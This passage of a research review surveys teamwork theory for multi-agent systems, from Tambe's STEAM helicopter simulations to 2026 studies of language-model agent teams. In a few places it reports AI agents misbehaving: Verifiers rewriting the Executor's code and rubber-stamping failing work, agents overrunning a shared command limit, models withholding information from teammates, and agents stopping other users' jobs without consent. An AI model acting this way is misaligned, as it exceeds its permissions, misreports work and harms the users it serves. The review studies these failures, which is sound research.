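The most detailed tests of these theories come from military training simulations. Tambe and colleagues built software pilots for companies of up to eight attack helicopters. In a typical mission, the company flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts check the position it will attack from. After the scouts report back, the others move forward, attack and return to base.

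In the first version, each pilot had its own plans and a set of hand-written rules for coordinating with others. One rule, for example, told a scout to inform the waiting helicopters when it had finished. Tambe, in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (1996), describes a three-day exercise in October 1995 with up to 400 agents on the simulated battlefield. The pilots, with about 1,000 rules each, carried out their tactics adequately but often failed as a team. These are some of the failures from this and other exercises in 1995 and 1996:

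- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- The commander decided that the mission was over and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off alone.
- The orders didn't assign anyone to scout, so the whole company waited at the holding point.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route without telling the others, and the company planned a detour around it anyway.
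- All the helicopters ran out of ammunition, but the company didn't conclude that the mission had to end.

Tambe attributes these failures to the team's goals being only implicit in the coordination rules. The waiting pilots had a rule for what to do when the scout's message arrived, but no representation of a joint activity in which some helicopters scout while others wait. They therefore couldn't infer that the crash had made their waiting pointless. The programmers could add a rule for each failure only after seeing it, and new failures kept appearing as the missions became more complicated.

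### Explicit team goals in STEAM

Tambe's solution was STEAM (Shell for TEAMwork), a set of about 300 general rules for acting as a team. It is based on joint intentions and borrows some ideas from SharedPlans. Programmers mark some goals as belonging to a team or subteam. For example, attacking the enemy is a team goal, while hiding one's helicopter behind a ridge is an individual one. Each pilot also keeps its own copy of what the team is supposed to believe, and may change that copy only during a team activity.

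To start a team activity, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if the team hasn't committed within a time limit. The others confirm in turn, and nobody begins until all have done so, which prevents a pilot from setting off alone. To end the activity, a pilot compares its private beliefs with a list of conditions under which the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. If a belief meets one of these conditions and the team doesn't know it, the pilot adopts the goal of telling the others. A commander that believes the fighting is over therefore has to inform the company before leaving.

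Programmers can also declare that a later step needs certain information. A pilot that sees a tank on the route tells the others to abandon the route and adds the tank's position and direction so they can avoid it. Joint persistent goals alone didn't provide this. In the shop, if someone had declared that B's interface needs the unit of `total`, A's message that the schema was finished would have included the unit. But someone still has to notice the dependency and declare it.

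STEAM also records how a team activity depends on its members' roles. If the activity requires role $c$ and at least one of $a$ and $b$, a programmer can write this as

$$(a \lor b) \land c$$

The pilots can then infer that losing $c$ makes the activity impossible, while losing only $a$ doesn't. When a necessary role is unfilled, the team adopts repair as a new joint goal. The pilots look for someone with the right abilities whose current duties aren't also essential. The replacement announces its new role and drops its old duties. If the orders assign no scout, a capable subteam can volunteer. If nobody can take over, the mission fails and the company returns to base instead of waiting forever.

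STEAM's team goals are explicit and shared, but agents can barely negotiate them. A pilot that disagrees with its leader about the next step follows the leader anyway, and Tambe left negotiation among agents for future work.

### When is a message worth sending?

If agents announced the start and end of every team activity, they would send a huge number of messages. Messages take time, and on a battlefield they can reveal a team's position. STEAM therefore compares the drawbacks of sending a message with the expected harm of leaving the others uninformed.

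Suppose a pilot learns a fact that ends a team activity. Ending it together is worth $B$ to the team, and sending a message costs $C_c$. With probability $\tau$ the others don't already know the fact, in which case silence leads to miscoordination at a cost of $C_{mt}$. Assuming that messages arrive, the expected values are

$$EU(\text{send}) = B - C_c, \qquad EU(\text{stay silent}) = B - \tau C_{mt}$$

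so the pilot should send the message if

$$\tau C_{mt} > C_c$$

When visibility is good, pilots don't announce that they have reached a point on the route, because the others can probably see this and little harm results if they miss it. Pilots do announce enemy tanks, even though the others may well have seen them, because missing a tank could do great harm. Suppose the team loses 100 points if the others miss a tank and 2 points for each message. The message is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the others haven't seen the tank is above 2%.

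Sometimes a pilot isn't sure that an event ends the activity. Let $\delta$ be the probability that it does, and $C_n$ the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The rule becomes

$$\delta\tau C_{mt} > C_c + (1-\delta)C_n$$

If $\delta$ is low and false alarms are harmful, the pilot can warn the others of a possible threat to the activity instead of telling them to stop.

The rule depends on accurate estimates. In practice, STEAM uses three values (low, medium and high), and programmers set the costs from their knowledge of the domain. To estimate $\tau$, STEAM assumes that agents in the same place can see the same things. That assumption wouldn't hold for coding agents with separate copies of a program, because they can't see each other's changes. For them $\tau$ would usually be high, which favors sending more messages.

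### What the helicopter experiments found

Tambe compared three kinds of team. Balanced teams used the decision rule, cautious teams sent every message, and reckless teams sent a message only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. In one experiment, teams of four flew the attack mission under six conditions that varied the penalty for sending messages, the visibility and what pilots could hear over the radio.

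The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team. The balanced team sent fewer messages when sending them carried a higher penalty, and more when poor visibility made it harder to know where everyone was. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because its members failed to send one necessary message.

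Sending everything slowed the simulation more as teams grew. Tambe limited each team to one workstation, which could not run more than six cautious agents in real time in the attack mission, or more than seven in a second mission, to transport troops.

The reckless team completed the standard transport mission with only one or two messages. Tambe takes this as a sign that the balanced team could have communicated less. But when the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team no longer acted appropriately, while the balanced team still did. A team that communicates little may therefore look efficient until something unexpected happens.

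The transport mission also used all 283 of STEAM's rules, for teams of up to 16 agents, and programmers didn't have to write any new coordination or communication rules. A simulated soccer team used only 110, partly because its players had trouble recognizing what their teammates were doing. Tambe estimates that reproducing STEAM's selective communication by hand could have taken more than 100 special-case plans for the attack mission alone.

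The evidence that explicit team goals improve coordination is less precise than the evidence about messages. Tambe reports that in test runs the new pilots avoided almost all the earlier failures. They also took part in about 10 exercises, where human pilots assessed them favorably. But Tambe doesn't give failure rates for the old and new versions on the same missions, and STEAM added team goals, commitments, monitoring and repair together, so the effect of team goals can't be separated from the rest. The individual failures still provide some support for explicit goals, because pilots that represent scouting as part of a joint activity can work out how a scout's crash affects the company, which the earlier pilots couldn't.

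### Mutual belief over unreliable channels

All these theories rely on mutual belief, but Jennings cites a proof by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that agents can't reach it when messages may get lost or delivery times are uncertain.

In the standard example, two army commanders will win if they attack together but lose if either attacks alone. Because their messengers may be captured, no number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. To see why, suppose some procedure did guarantee one, and take the version with the fewest messages. The commander who sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, so must attack either way. The other commander must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive, or the first would be attacking alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure used as few messages as possible.

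Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. They also mention using $q$ as an escape clause, which partially solves the problem. For example, the agents can agree in advance that their commitment ends on a certain date, regardless of the goal's status.

Tambe instead weakens the duty to inform teammates. Pilots have to inform each other only if the benefit outweighs the burden of communicating, and they must look for less burdensome ways to do it. In return, team members must watch what their teammates are doing and infer what those teammates know. A STEAM leader also repeats its request until the others respond. This fixed a case where radio interference had left a company waiting indefinitely. Repetition doesn't refute the proof, but agents rarely need certainty. If each message independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being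 lost, the chance of losing all five copies of a message is one in 10 billion.

A common record can help, because agents that read the same file don't have to reconstruct its contents from messages. But according to Jennings, agents could have a truly shared mental state only if one common structure held all their beliefs about the joint commitment and none had private beliefs about it. A record doesn't fully meet this condition, because an agent that discovers a problem knows about it before writing it down. Other agents may also be working from an older version, so it would help if the record showed which version each agent has acknowledged.

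For language-model agents on one server, lost messages are probably a smaller problem than messages that arrive but have no effect, like the ones the coding agents ignored. Even a perfect channel can't create mutual belief if the receiver doesn't take the message into account.

### Sincere agents that remember their promises

The theories also assume that agents mean what they promise. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't protect against deception or provide a way to recognize a genuine commitment. If one party secretly lacks the goal, there is no joint commitment, even if the other party believes there is. Suspicion alone can prevent one, because the agents then don't mutually believe that they share the goal. Levesque and colleagues compare this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

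Honest mistakes can also make a team drop a goal too early. A joint persistent goal ends when the team mutually believes that it has achieved $p$, even if this belief is false. If an agent mistakenly reports that it has added a check to a program and everyone believes it, the team can drop the goal without violating the definition, although the check is still missing.

Finally, an agent has to remember its commitments and notice when they require it to act. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents know their own beliefs and goals perfectly. STEAM comes close to this in software, because its rules automatically compare a pilot's beliefs with the conditions for ending each team activity. A language-model agent's promise is just text in its instructions, messages or notes, and the agent may fail to act on it, as the coding agents' broken promises show. A program outside the model could store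 each commitment and check the conditions for ending it, much as STEAM's rules do.

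## Do shared plans help teams of language models?

Studies of language models often change several things at once, as Tambe's helicopter experiments did. A team with a shared plan may also exchange more messages, use more computation or have a coordinator, and any of these could explain a better result.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares teams with and without a structure while keeping everything else the same. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list what to hold fixed: the model and its settings, the tools, the prompt template for each role, the maximum length of each response, and the questions. If two teams differ both in how they are organized and in what they can find out, we can't be certain that organization caused a difference in their results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov credit this criticism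 to Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, divide a planner's probability of failure into two parts:

$$R = V(H) + e(H)$$

Here $H$ is the information available when the planner decides, $V(H)$ is the lowest failure probability achievable with that information, and $e(H)$ is the added failure probability from using it badly. Reviewing a plan without looking anything up can reduce only $e(H)$, while opening a new record can reduce $V(H)$. A shared plan might reduce either term, because it can give agents new facts or help them use the facts they have.

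The budget for tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) is harder to settle. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov let the total vary and report it. They argue that agents passing work along a chain naturally read more text than agents working separately, and that limiting their tokens would change the design being tested. This makes sense when choosing between finished systems. But if a team with a plan uses three times as many tokens as a team without one, the team without a plan might have done equally well with the same number. A test of the plan itself therefore also needs a comparison with equal budgets.

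Even with equal budgets, "shared plan" can refer to several things. The online shop's three agents could work in five different ways, all with the same model:

| Version | What the agents have |
|---|---|
| Separate | Only their own assignments |
| Shared facts | Also a plain list of relevant facts, such as the unit of `total` |
| Shared goals | The same facts, plus everyone's goals and dependencies |
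| Central control | Only a coordinator sees the goals and dependencies, and tells each agent what to do |
| Enforcement | Shared goals, plus software that blocks actions that break the plan |

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of information. Comparing shared facts with shared goals shows the effect of writing down goals, and comparing shared goals with the last two versions shows the effects of central control and enforcement. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 make one or two of these comparisons.

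Access to more facts can greatly improve accuracy on its own. *HiddenBench*, the benchmark in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, has 65 tasks in which each member of a group knows only some of the facts. Across 15 models, groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. If a researcher gave one team a complete plan and another team nothing, a gain of this size could come entirely from the facts in the plan.

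A good test also measures how the plan helped. Agents might avoid duplicating a task because they can see that another agent has claimed it, wait for a result they need, or notice an incompatible interface before building on it. *When Plans Collide*, a study of pairs of negotiating agents, similarly separates learning what a partner needs, agreeing on a plan and carrying it out, whereas a final score doesn't show which of these went wrong.

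### Five ways to organize one model

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov applied their rules to forecasting, using Claude Opus 4.6 agents and 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All the questions were settled after the model's training data ended. The agents could see the market's past prices but could not search the web. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

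| Team | How it works | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One agent researches, the next analyzes, the last forecasts | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Independent | Three agents forecast separately and software combines their answers | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their work | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | Three agents read each other's forecasts and revise their own | 0.170 | 36,015 |
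| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |

None of the ten differences between pairs of teams was statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Repeating the market's price would have scored 0.152, better than every team. The orchestrator used about three times as many tokens as the independent agents, and their scores differed by 0.0002 on the questions that every team completed. Detecting a difference that small would take more than a million questions.

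This study meets the requirement of equal information better than most, although the token totals varied. But no team had a written record of goals and dependencies, so the study tests organization in general rather than shared plans. Forecasting a single probability also involves few dependencies, so there was little for a plan to coordinate.

Individual questions suggest that organization can still matter. On a question about the price of crude oil, where the answer turned out to be yes, the pipeline gave yes an 85% chance and the independent agents 58%, while the consensus team gave it 15% and the debating agents 12%. On a football bet, where the answer was also yes, none of the teams had useful information. The other four answered 50%, but the pipeline answered 25%. The researchers picked these questions because the teams disagreed most on them, so they show possible failures but not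 how common those failures are.

### Roles in the prompt and roles in the operating system

Software teams often divide work by role. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Planner reads the full requirements but can't change the program. An Executor changes the program but sees only a short brief and what the Planner passes on. A Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. The operating system enforces these limits by running each agent in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools.

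Kim and colleagues compared roles enforced by the system with roles that were only described in the prompt, using 400 valid runs across 25 tasks and three families of models. The pass rates did not differ significantly, but the agents behaved very differently. Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times when the prompt only described the roles and 72 times when the system enforced them. With enforcement, cases of the Executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416.

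The comparison isn't fully fair, because the agents with prompt-only roles also shared tools and a message history, which the enforced teams didn't. A benefit from stricter roles could have been canceled out by the harm from missing messages. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a third version, in which the system enforced the roles but the agents shared their history, and they report that the results were inconclusive.

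A Verifier that rewrites the code is no longer an independent check, so the agents' conduct matters even when the pass rate stays the same. The Verifiers were also poor at checking, and approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests. Some approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that the work was done. In a separate comparison on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, while removing the Planner lowered it by 2.4 points.

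In the same comparison, the full team scored only 0.5 points higher than one agent with access to everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason for the small gain is that details were lost between agents. About 79% of the critical terms in the requirements appeared in the Planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in what the Executor read and wrote through its tools. The true loss may be smaller, since an Executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording. Still, a plan passed on as a summary is only partly shared, and an agent that could read the requirements directly would not have this problem.

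The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the three easiest fifths. Part of this pattern may be due to luck, because any second attempt will tend to score higher on the tasks where the first did worst and lower on those where it did best. A comparison between models, which depends less on luck in individual tasks, showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly alone, and its pass rate rose by 20 percentage points when it worked as a team, while the pass rate of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 rose by only 2.

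### When an agent can't know enough

Details lost between agents matter most when the right action depends on them. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for when an agent can always choose a valid action. Let $x$ be a possible state of the world, $C(x)$ the set of actions that are valid in it, and $\Omega(x)$ what the agent sees. The agent can always be right if and only if

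$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x)\neq\emptyset \quad \text{for every observation } y$$

In words, all the situations that look the same to the agent must have at least one valid action in common. An agent that decides from what it sees must do the same thing in all of these situations, so it can be right every time only if one action is valid in all of them. If such an action exists, the agent can choose it.

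In the shop, agent B sees a column called `total` and can't tell whether it holds euros or cents. B should print euros as they are, with a euro sign, but divide cents by 100 first. Neither action is valid in both cases, so B can't be reliably right, however capable it is. If $k$ situations look the same to an agent and no two of them share a valid action, no strategy, even a random one, can guarantee a success rate above $1/k$.

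The condition suggests two remedies. B could learn the unit from a shared record or by checking the database. Or A could supply and maintain a function that formats prices. Calling that function would be valid in both situations, so B would no longer need to know the unit. This second remedy removes the dependency, which is sometimes better than recording it.

Heng tested the condition with a log of 60 changes that three teams had made to one setting. The agent had to name the setting's current version. When the whole log was visible, GPT-6 Sol answered all 40 tasks correctly. When the last change was hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 of the 40 right, which is within the margin of error of guessing. Longer reasoning, a second agent as a reviewer, and a majority vote didn't help. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the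 score back to 40 out of 40.

The result held for two Claude models on 80 new tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 to 21 right without the missing fact, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6. Haiku did worse than guessing because it nearly always answered as if the hidden change had made no difference. B makes the same kind of mistake in the shop when it relies on its old copy of the code.

The test is clean because only one fact differs between the conditions. But that fact concerns the state of the work, so the result shows the value of shared information and provides little evidence about shared goals. Heng also built the tasks so that nobody could work out the hidden change, which means the scores don't measure how often agents face such situations in practice.

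### What the record has to contain

By the same reasoning, a record is good enough for checking proposed actions only if it distinguishes any two situations in which different actions are valid. For example, a request for five more test runs can be judged only if the record shows how much budget is left, not just whether any is left. If the shop's record read "schema finished", B would likewise be unable to choose.

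Two equally short entries can also differ in what they let the reader do. In an example from Ao and colleagues, a service center can handle 11 of 12 appointments and needs an outside provider for the last one. A specialist can report either whether a particular provider is available or whether any provider is. With the first report, the planner may be able to complete the plan immediately. The second doesn't identify a provider, but the planner can use it to decide whether searching further is worthwhile.

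A shared plan may help more if it describes the agents as well as the tasks. *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) found that a planner assigned tasks better when it had explicit information about what each worker could do, particularly when some workers were weak.

A record also has to change when the rules do. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects in which new approval requirements appeared partway through. A program that rechecked which facts mattered after each new rule needed to share 28% as much, by cost, as one that shared everything, and it made no avoidable errors. A record that kept its original fields allowed 3,961 invalid actions with the old rules and blocked 2,618 valid ones with the new rules. The simulation included no language models, so it supports the logic of keeping a record current but doesn't show whether agents would do so.

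### Seeing a limit and enforcing it

An agent with complete information can still act against the team's interests, or just lose track. Heng studied this on a TeamBench task that allows the whole team 20 command runs. All the teams used GPT-6 Sol, and each version had five runs:

| Version | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Live count visible to the agents | 4 of 5 |
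| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 commands for the Executor, 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 |

The live count lowered the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but that was still well over the limit, even though the team had a Planner and a Verifier that could have intervened. Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner, meaning a part of the system that has access to the total and can refuse an action. Naming one agent as leader isn't enough if it can only advise the others.

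The zeros aren't surprising, because the limit blocks every command after the 20th. The agents made about as much progress on the task with the limit as without it, so many of the commands they ran without it were apparently of little value.

This is one of the closest available comparisons between a structure that agents read and one that software enforces, because both versions had the same model, tools and live count. However, the enforced version had one additional check before submission, and each version had only five runs. Even so, the difference between 4 of 5 and 0 of 5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

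Quotas also let the team enforce the limit without a coordinator making decisions during the work. If every agent stays within its own quota, the total can't exceed 20 commands, but one agent can't use another's leftover commands.

In an earlier version of the experiment, enforcement made no difference, and the ordinary and guarded teams each passed one run in nine. The software was counting entries in an internal ledger, but the limit the agents were exceeding was on shell commands. A software rule is only useful if it measures the behavior it is meant to limit, and someone has to notice when it doesn't.

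### Parts that agree in pairs but not as a whole

Perhaps the most obvious benefit to expect from a shared plan is earlier detection of mismatched interfaces. Agents can miss errors if they only compare assumptions with one partner at a time. In one of Heng's examples, three agents share one beam, and each records its length in a different unit. A design agent converts meters to millimeters, a fabrication agent converts millimeters to inches, and a cost agent converts inches back to meters. The fabrication agent divides by 25 instead of 25.4. Each step looks plausible, but a 1-meter beam comes back as 1.016 meters. The error becomes visible only when someone follows the length through all three conversions.

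An older result from database theory shows that pairwise checks are enough when the connections between agents form a tree, meaning they have no loops. This is a good argument for a common record. If three agents each compare notes with the other two, they form a loop. If all three instead compare their work with one common record, the connections form a star, which has no loops. This works only if the record contains all the facts they share.

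Heng tested the problem on language models by having them match terms between several databases, such as "author" in one and "writer" in another. When a single agent saw all the proposed matches, it left no contradictions in any of 40 tasks. When a separate agent handled each pair of databases, contradictions remained in 9 of the 40. Typically, a chain of matches equated two different terms from the same database. Rechecking each pair found none of these contradictions, while checking the whole network found them in all nine tasks.

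The system detected mismatches well but was less successful at repairing them. It told every agent in a contradictory chain about the problem, and each removed its own match. The agents deleted 47 matches when nine would have been enough, so accuracy fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They had a record but no procedure for negotiating who should change what, and the record alone did not prevent the unnecessary deletions.

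### Waiting for others and replacing old plans

Correct ordering is easier to enforce, because software can make an agent wait until another has finished. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two video games. A language model coordinates the players by writing a list of actions for each of them in a single call. Besides moves and attacks, a list can include steps that make a player wait until another player has started or finished a certain action, or until something in the game reaches a certain state.

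Simple game-playing programs then carry out the lists. Software draws an arrow from each waiting player to the player it is waiting for. If the arrows form a circle, none of the players in it can continue, and the coordinator makes a new plan. In the shop, C's list could begin by having C wait for A to finish the schema. If A's list also made A wait for C's tests, the software would detect the deadlock before either had lost much time.

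A plan can also become outdated when the situation changes. A small neural network monitors the players and objects that the remaining steps depend on, and calls the coordinator if the plan no longer seems valid. In tests it caught 99% of outdated plans, though about 27% of its alarms were false.

The first game was Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup. SyncPlan completed between 88% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the kitchen and on whether the researchers caused disruptions such as a dropped onion. On average, this was about 10.6 percentage points more than the best other language-model method in each setting. The paper's figure of 12.2 is the average gain over a single method, DPT-Agent. In one kitchen, a program trained specifically for the game completed 96% of the tasks, compared with SyncPlan's 88%.

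But the full version of SyncPlan uses a model with extra training on the game, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the plan. The comparison is fairer in the second game, Honor of Kings, a five-against-five battle game. With Gemini 3.5 Flash and no extra training, SyncPlan completed 72.1% of tasks and DPT-Agent completed 68.7%. With DeepSeek-R1, they completed 74.4% and 71.4%. These gains of about three points are within the margin of error. SyncPlan was also two to three times as fast, which matters in a real-time game. With extra training, it completed 86.3% of tasks.

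You and colleagues also tested the system without its detector for outdated plans. This made no difference when the researchers left the game undisturbed, because nothing invalidated the plan. When they disrupted the game, removing the detector lowered success from 94% to 82% in one Overcooked kitchen, though with wide margins of error, and from 86% to 71% in Honor of Kings. Replanning at regular intervals instead lowered success in the disrupted kitchen to 24%, apparently because new plans kept interrupting half-finished ones.

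There is decent evidence that revising a plan helps when something invalidates it. Some of that benefit comes from new information, since every new plan takes the current state of the game into account. The experiments didn't include a version without the waiting steps, so how much the explicit ordering contributes is unknown. The players never read the plan or object to it, so SyncPlan is a case of central control and enforcement, without shared goals among the agents.

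*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for specifying which agent sends what to whom, and when. Workflows written in this language can't deadlock. In one example, two models assess whether a patient has sepsis and exchange their reasons until they agree or reach a limit. One model decides whether to continue and tells the other, so they can't both end up waiting for each other. The guarantee covers the order of the messages, but not whether the diagnosis is right or whether each call to a model finishes.

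There is less new evidence about duplicated tasks, and the best still comes from Decker's simulations and the tests of LATTE.

### Agents that read one objective differently

A shared plan also depends on agents understanding it in the same way. *Semantic Consensus* (Acharya, 2026) describes what can happen when they don't. After a customer complains, a support agent marks the case as resolved with a refund while a compliance agent puts the customer's account on hold. Both agents follow the company's general aim of handling the case properly. Because they change different records, ordinary checks don't find a conflict, and the company issues a refund on a frozen account.

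Acharya uses the term "semantic intent divergence" for agents that begin with the same objective but form conflicting plans because each interprets the objective using its own instructions, history and data. Two plans conflict if carrying out both would produce a contradiction, a state that the company's procedures don't allow, or a violation of its policies.

The proposed solution makes agents register each action before taking it, along with the conditions it needs and the result it should have. Software compares the registered actions and blocks those that seem to conflict. Conflicts are settled by company policy first, then by the agents' areas of authority, then by order of registration. If none of these settles the matter, a human does. Agents also receive a shared model of the company's procedures, which defines terms such as "resolved" and "completed". This system is fairly close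 to an explicit and enforced goal structure, though the agents have no way to argue for a different outcome.

| Version | Workflows completed | Share of real conflicts detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict management | 0.2% | | |
| Fixed message formats | 0.8% | 21.4% | 100% |
| A judge that checks actions afterward | 25.1% | 66.3% | 93.2% |
| Blocking beforehand, no shared procedures | 100% | 65.4% | 28.7% |
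| Blocking beforehand, with shared procedures | 100% | 65.2% | 27.9% |

The judge and the blocking systems detected about the same share of the conflicts, so the difference in completed workflows seems to come from when they checked. If a judge finds a conflict after the refund has gone out, it is too late to stop the refund. The shared model of procedures had no measurable benefit. Acharya expects it to prevent false alarms when agents use different words for the same thing, but the share of alarms that were correct was slightly lower with it than without it.

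These results come from 600 simulated runs with no live language models, so no agent interpreted an objective. The simulation also generated conflicts from patterns that Acharya had written. A success rate of 100% is hard to reconcile with a system that missed a third of the conflicts, since a completed workflow was supposed to have no unresolved conflicts. The study gives a useful definition of the problem and a plausible argument for checking actions beforehand, but it doesn't establish how often agents misread a shared objective or that a shared description of procedures would help them.

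### Getting agents to act on a change

If a record changes while an agent is working, the agent may continue to use what it read earlier. Heng tested this in a simulated telephone company, where an assistant changes a customer's account. In some cases, Heng changed a fact after the assistant had read it but before the assistant used it. Checking the action against company rules didn't help, because the rules still allowed it, and the assistant used the outdated fact in all 10 cases. This never happened when software compared the version the assistant had read with the current one.

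In other cases, Heng quietly undid a change the assistant had made. When the assistant wasn't told, it almost always treated the job as done. After a single notice from the software, it redid the change in all 15 cases. But where an ordinary rule already covered the problem, the more elaborate system did no better, and both versions scored an average of 0.86. The benefit came from tracking a fact that nothing else tracked. Heng caused all these problems deliberately, so how often they occur in real use is unknown.

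Updating a shared record isn't always enough to make agents update their work. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for agents that share data, tested software that fetched the latest version of the data for an agent but didn't make the agent redo what it had written. The final result was just as corrupted as without the update. This supports *AECP*'s rule that agents have to revisit a changed interface.

Some agents don't pass on information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put language models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others and were instructed to cooperate. Several capable models withheld information anyway, even though they understood the group's objective. To find out why teams failed, the researchers separately automated asking for information and providing it. An explicit protocol doubled the performance of models that were willing to share but had trouble carrying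 out the exchange. Models that withheld information responded instead to a small reward for sharing.

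## Do shared priorities help agents that serve different users?

When agents work for the same person, withholding useful information from each other is a mistake, but it is harder to judge when they work for different people. People increasingly have their own agents use shared resources such as a code repository, a calendar or a compute budget, and these agents have no common goal unless someone gives them one.

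Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios of this kind in four simulated environments. In each scenario, several users make requests that compete for something limited. The 74 scenarios from three of the environments form a benchmark called MAMUBench. The researchers compared three main arrangements, using up to five models:

- Coordinator: one agent receives every user's request and acts for everyone.
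- Silent team: each user has a separate agent, and the agents can't message each other.
- Peer-to-peer team: each user has a separate agent, and the agents can send messages.

In one compute scenario, four researchers have queued overnight jobs that need 288 million tokens, but their budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for a launch review on Monday, and Viktor needs 54 million for a paper. Omar needs 72 million for routine checks. Rosa needs 90 million but says her job can wait until Friday. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's. All the jobs start automatically, so unless the agents stop some early, the budget will go to work that never finishes.

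The table shows results for two Claude models. For the budget and the merge queue, the percentages are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out. For the personal assistants, they are how often the final order or booking respected one user's explicit request.

| Environment | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team with messages, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team with messages, Sonnet 5 |
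|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did even worse on the compute budget, at 7% and 2%, and rarely respected the user's request in the personal assistant environment. The researchers screened for clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well, which may partly explain the size of the clinic gap.

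In the compute budget scenario, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well even when its agents treat individual users badly.

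### A lead with a rule for ranking jobs

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the compute teams. In some versions, only the lead could change the jobs. In others, it only gave directions, but the users' agents knew it had the final say. Every version beat the team without a lead at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

In one version, the lead also had to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, and not reward agents for being cooperative or quick to reply. With this value rule, teams of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. Further rules about releasing unused budget and following the lead's decisions made almost no difference.

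A lead adds authority, but these leads also had a goal that the coordinator lacked. Even without the value rule, they were told to treat all the jobs as one portfolio, spend the budget where it did the most good, and not aim for equal shares. The coordinator's instructions ended by telling it to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. Provider errors also removed many Sonnet 5 runs, leaving only 43 of 160 for eight-user teams with an advisory lead and the value rule.

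### Goals, authority and procedure in the merge queue

The merge queue separates these factors better. Four users each want a fix merged into the same repository before a release closes, and every fix must first pass automatic checks on one or two shared machines. In the hardest scenario, checking all four fixes takes 130 minutes on one machine, but only 105 are available. The best plan merges a security fix and two others, and leaves out a fix to how some documentation examples display.

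The researchers had already told every agent that not everything would fit and to include the most valuable set. The agents therefore shared a written goal but had no common ranking. Among pairs of merged fixes, the teams followed the order of value only 19% to 49% of the time. The coordinator, which had read all four users' messages, did so 97% to 100% of the time.

The researchers tried adding different kinds of help. These are the average results over three scenarios:

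| What the team had | What this added | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | | 81% | 78% | 16 to 20 |
| A charter | Shared goal, value rule, procedure | 84% | 80% | 18 to 20 |
| The charter and a definition of value | A clearer shared goal | 96% | 85% | 5 |
| The release manager's priority order | Shared priorities | 96% | 83% | 5 |
| The order and a rule to drop the last fix | Shared priorities, procedure | 81% | 98% | 4 or 5 |
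| The order and a lead | Shared priorities, authority | 76% | 83% | 5 |
| The order, a lead and a cut line | Shared priorities, authority, procedure | 97% | 97% | 5 |

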